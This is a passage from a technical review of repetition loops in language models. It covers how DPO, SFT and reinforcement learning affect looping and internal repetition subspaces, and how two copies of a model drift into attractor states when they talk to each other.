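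Other developers have reduced repetition much more with DPO. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), three epochs of DPO at ten times this learning rate cut repetition from between 13% and 60% to at most 2% in three problem cases, each with 25 to 30 test items. *DeLoop* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as an agent that solves coding tasks step by step. The agent got stuck repeating an action in 6.5% of tasks after DPO, 29.7% after further SFT on successful solutions, and 2.3% after a final round of DPO. But too little training can make a model more repetitive, as DPO on 218 pairs for 28 steps did in *One Byte, One Token* (2026).

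None of these studies examined hidden states, but they show that DPO can nearly eliminate some loops, which makes a fairer test of the reweighting claim possible. Researchers could train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with DPO until both loop equally rarely, then compare their subspaces. They would also need to test more than one base model, because all the controlled runs started from Llama-3.1-8B.

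DPO's effect on the repetition subspace is a poor guide to the effect of reinforcement learning, which would have to be tested in separate runs. By broader measures, DPO and SFT both increase the spread of a model's representations, whereas reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduces it.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Public models offer a wider but less controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues' survey includes ten pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In nine of the pairs, the tuned model had a lower repetition score before steering. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.86 to 0.68 in Gemma-2-2B.

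The subspace remained even though the tuned models repeated themselves less. In activation space, it separated repetitive from normal text less well in six of the tuned models and better in four, while steering had a larger effect in seven. Instruction tuning seems to make models less likely to repeat themselves without removing the internal activity that accompanies repetition. This fits Vera Zúñiga's matched pair, in which instruction tuning left the class of the two-token map unchanged. Developers combine SFT, preference training and other steps, so we can't tell from these pairs which step was responsible.

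Post-training can reduce loops in text, according to most counts. *One Byte, One Token* describes a 27-billion-parameter model without post-training that repeated an eight-item sequence in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model. In *Jais 3*, the average loop rate was 13.8% after SFT and 1.2% after preference training aimed at loops, and reinforcement learning did not bring the loops back. Training for long reasoning can increase loops, since statement loops on LoopBench were common only in reasoning models. The survey of 23 models includes no dedicated reasoning model, so it can't show whether those loops use the same subspace.

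### Two copies of a model in conversation

Experiments posted on an online forum in early 2026 looked for attractors by having two copies of the same model talk to each other for 30 turns after an open-ended prompt, such as an invitation to discuss whatever they wanted. Many models ended up in a characteristic kind of conversation. GPT-5.2, for example, designed frameworks and procedures. When prompted to talk about climbing, its two copies ended up sending each other the same two remarks about how gyms grade their routes.

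As a rough test for a basin of attraction, the experimenter then tried to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual topic. A system prompt forbade frameworks, protocols and versioned drafts, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter combined this prohibition with the request to discuss climbing, the copies stayed on that subject in all three runs, though they discussed it in a very technical way.

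Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using seven models and 20 controversial topics. They turned each message into a vector with a text-embedding model and tracked the conversation through the resulting space. Two copies of one model moved toward a stable region that depended on the model rather than the topic, and pairs of different models usually ended between the two models' regions. The set-up can still affect the outcome. In the informal trials of *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, two copies of Claude argued over which was the real one or began to greet the human running the experiment.

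The forum experiments also covered Olmo, a family of open models whose developers release checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of training. These allow a comparison within one family:

- Early in SFT, the copies repeated a list of an assistant's duties, followed by a growing chain of postscripts.
- At step 6,000 of SFT, all five conversations locked into exact two-step loops. In some, both copies kept sending the same polite offer of help, and in others they alternated between two stock phrases.
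- After DPO, the conversations were much more varied, with programming tutorials and fantasy stories that moved forward.
- Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and biology at length. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had dwindled to short, meditative lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

A reader of the forum post compressed the transcripts, which gives a crude measure of repetition because repetitive text shrinks more. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo, transcripts from SFT checkpoints shrank by factors of 17 to 54. The factor was 16 after DPO and 15 to 17 during and after reinforcement learning. As in *DeLoop*, the models looped more after SFT than after preference training.

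The experimenter tentatively suggests that a long conversation without a user becomes so unlike the post-training data that the model stops behaving as an assistant and reverts to the behaviour of the base model, which tends to repeat itself. As evidence, the experimenter notes that Olmo's loops looked most like base-model output early in SFT and became more coherent later.

This explanation concerns the model's internal state, but all the evidence for it is text. Even Ko and Geiping's vectors represent the messages' content, not what the speaking model computed. Because Olmo's checkpoints are public, researchers could feed the looping transcripts to both the base model and a later checkpoint and compare their hidden states token by token. If the explanation is right, the two models' states should grow more alike as the conversation degenerates. They could use ordinary conversations of the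 same length, and transcripts with an unrelated message pasted in many times, as controls.

The text of the loops is partly evidence against a return to the base model. SFT teaches the model to offer help, and a model that had lost this training would be unlikely to keep repeating such offers. The exact loops were also most complete well into SFT, although the model was closest to its base version at the start. A simpler explanation is that each copy treats the other's offer of help as a user's message and answers with its own offer. Once the context contains two or three identical messages, self-reinforcement can keep the exchange going without any return to the base model.
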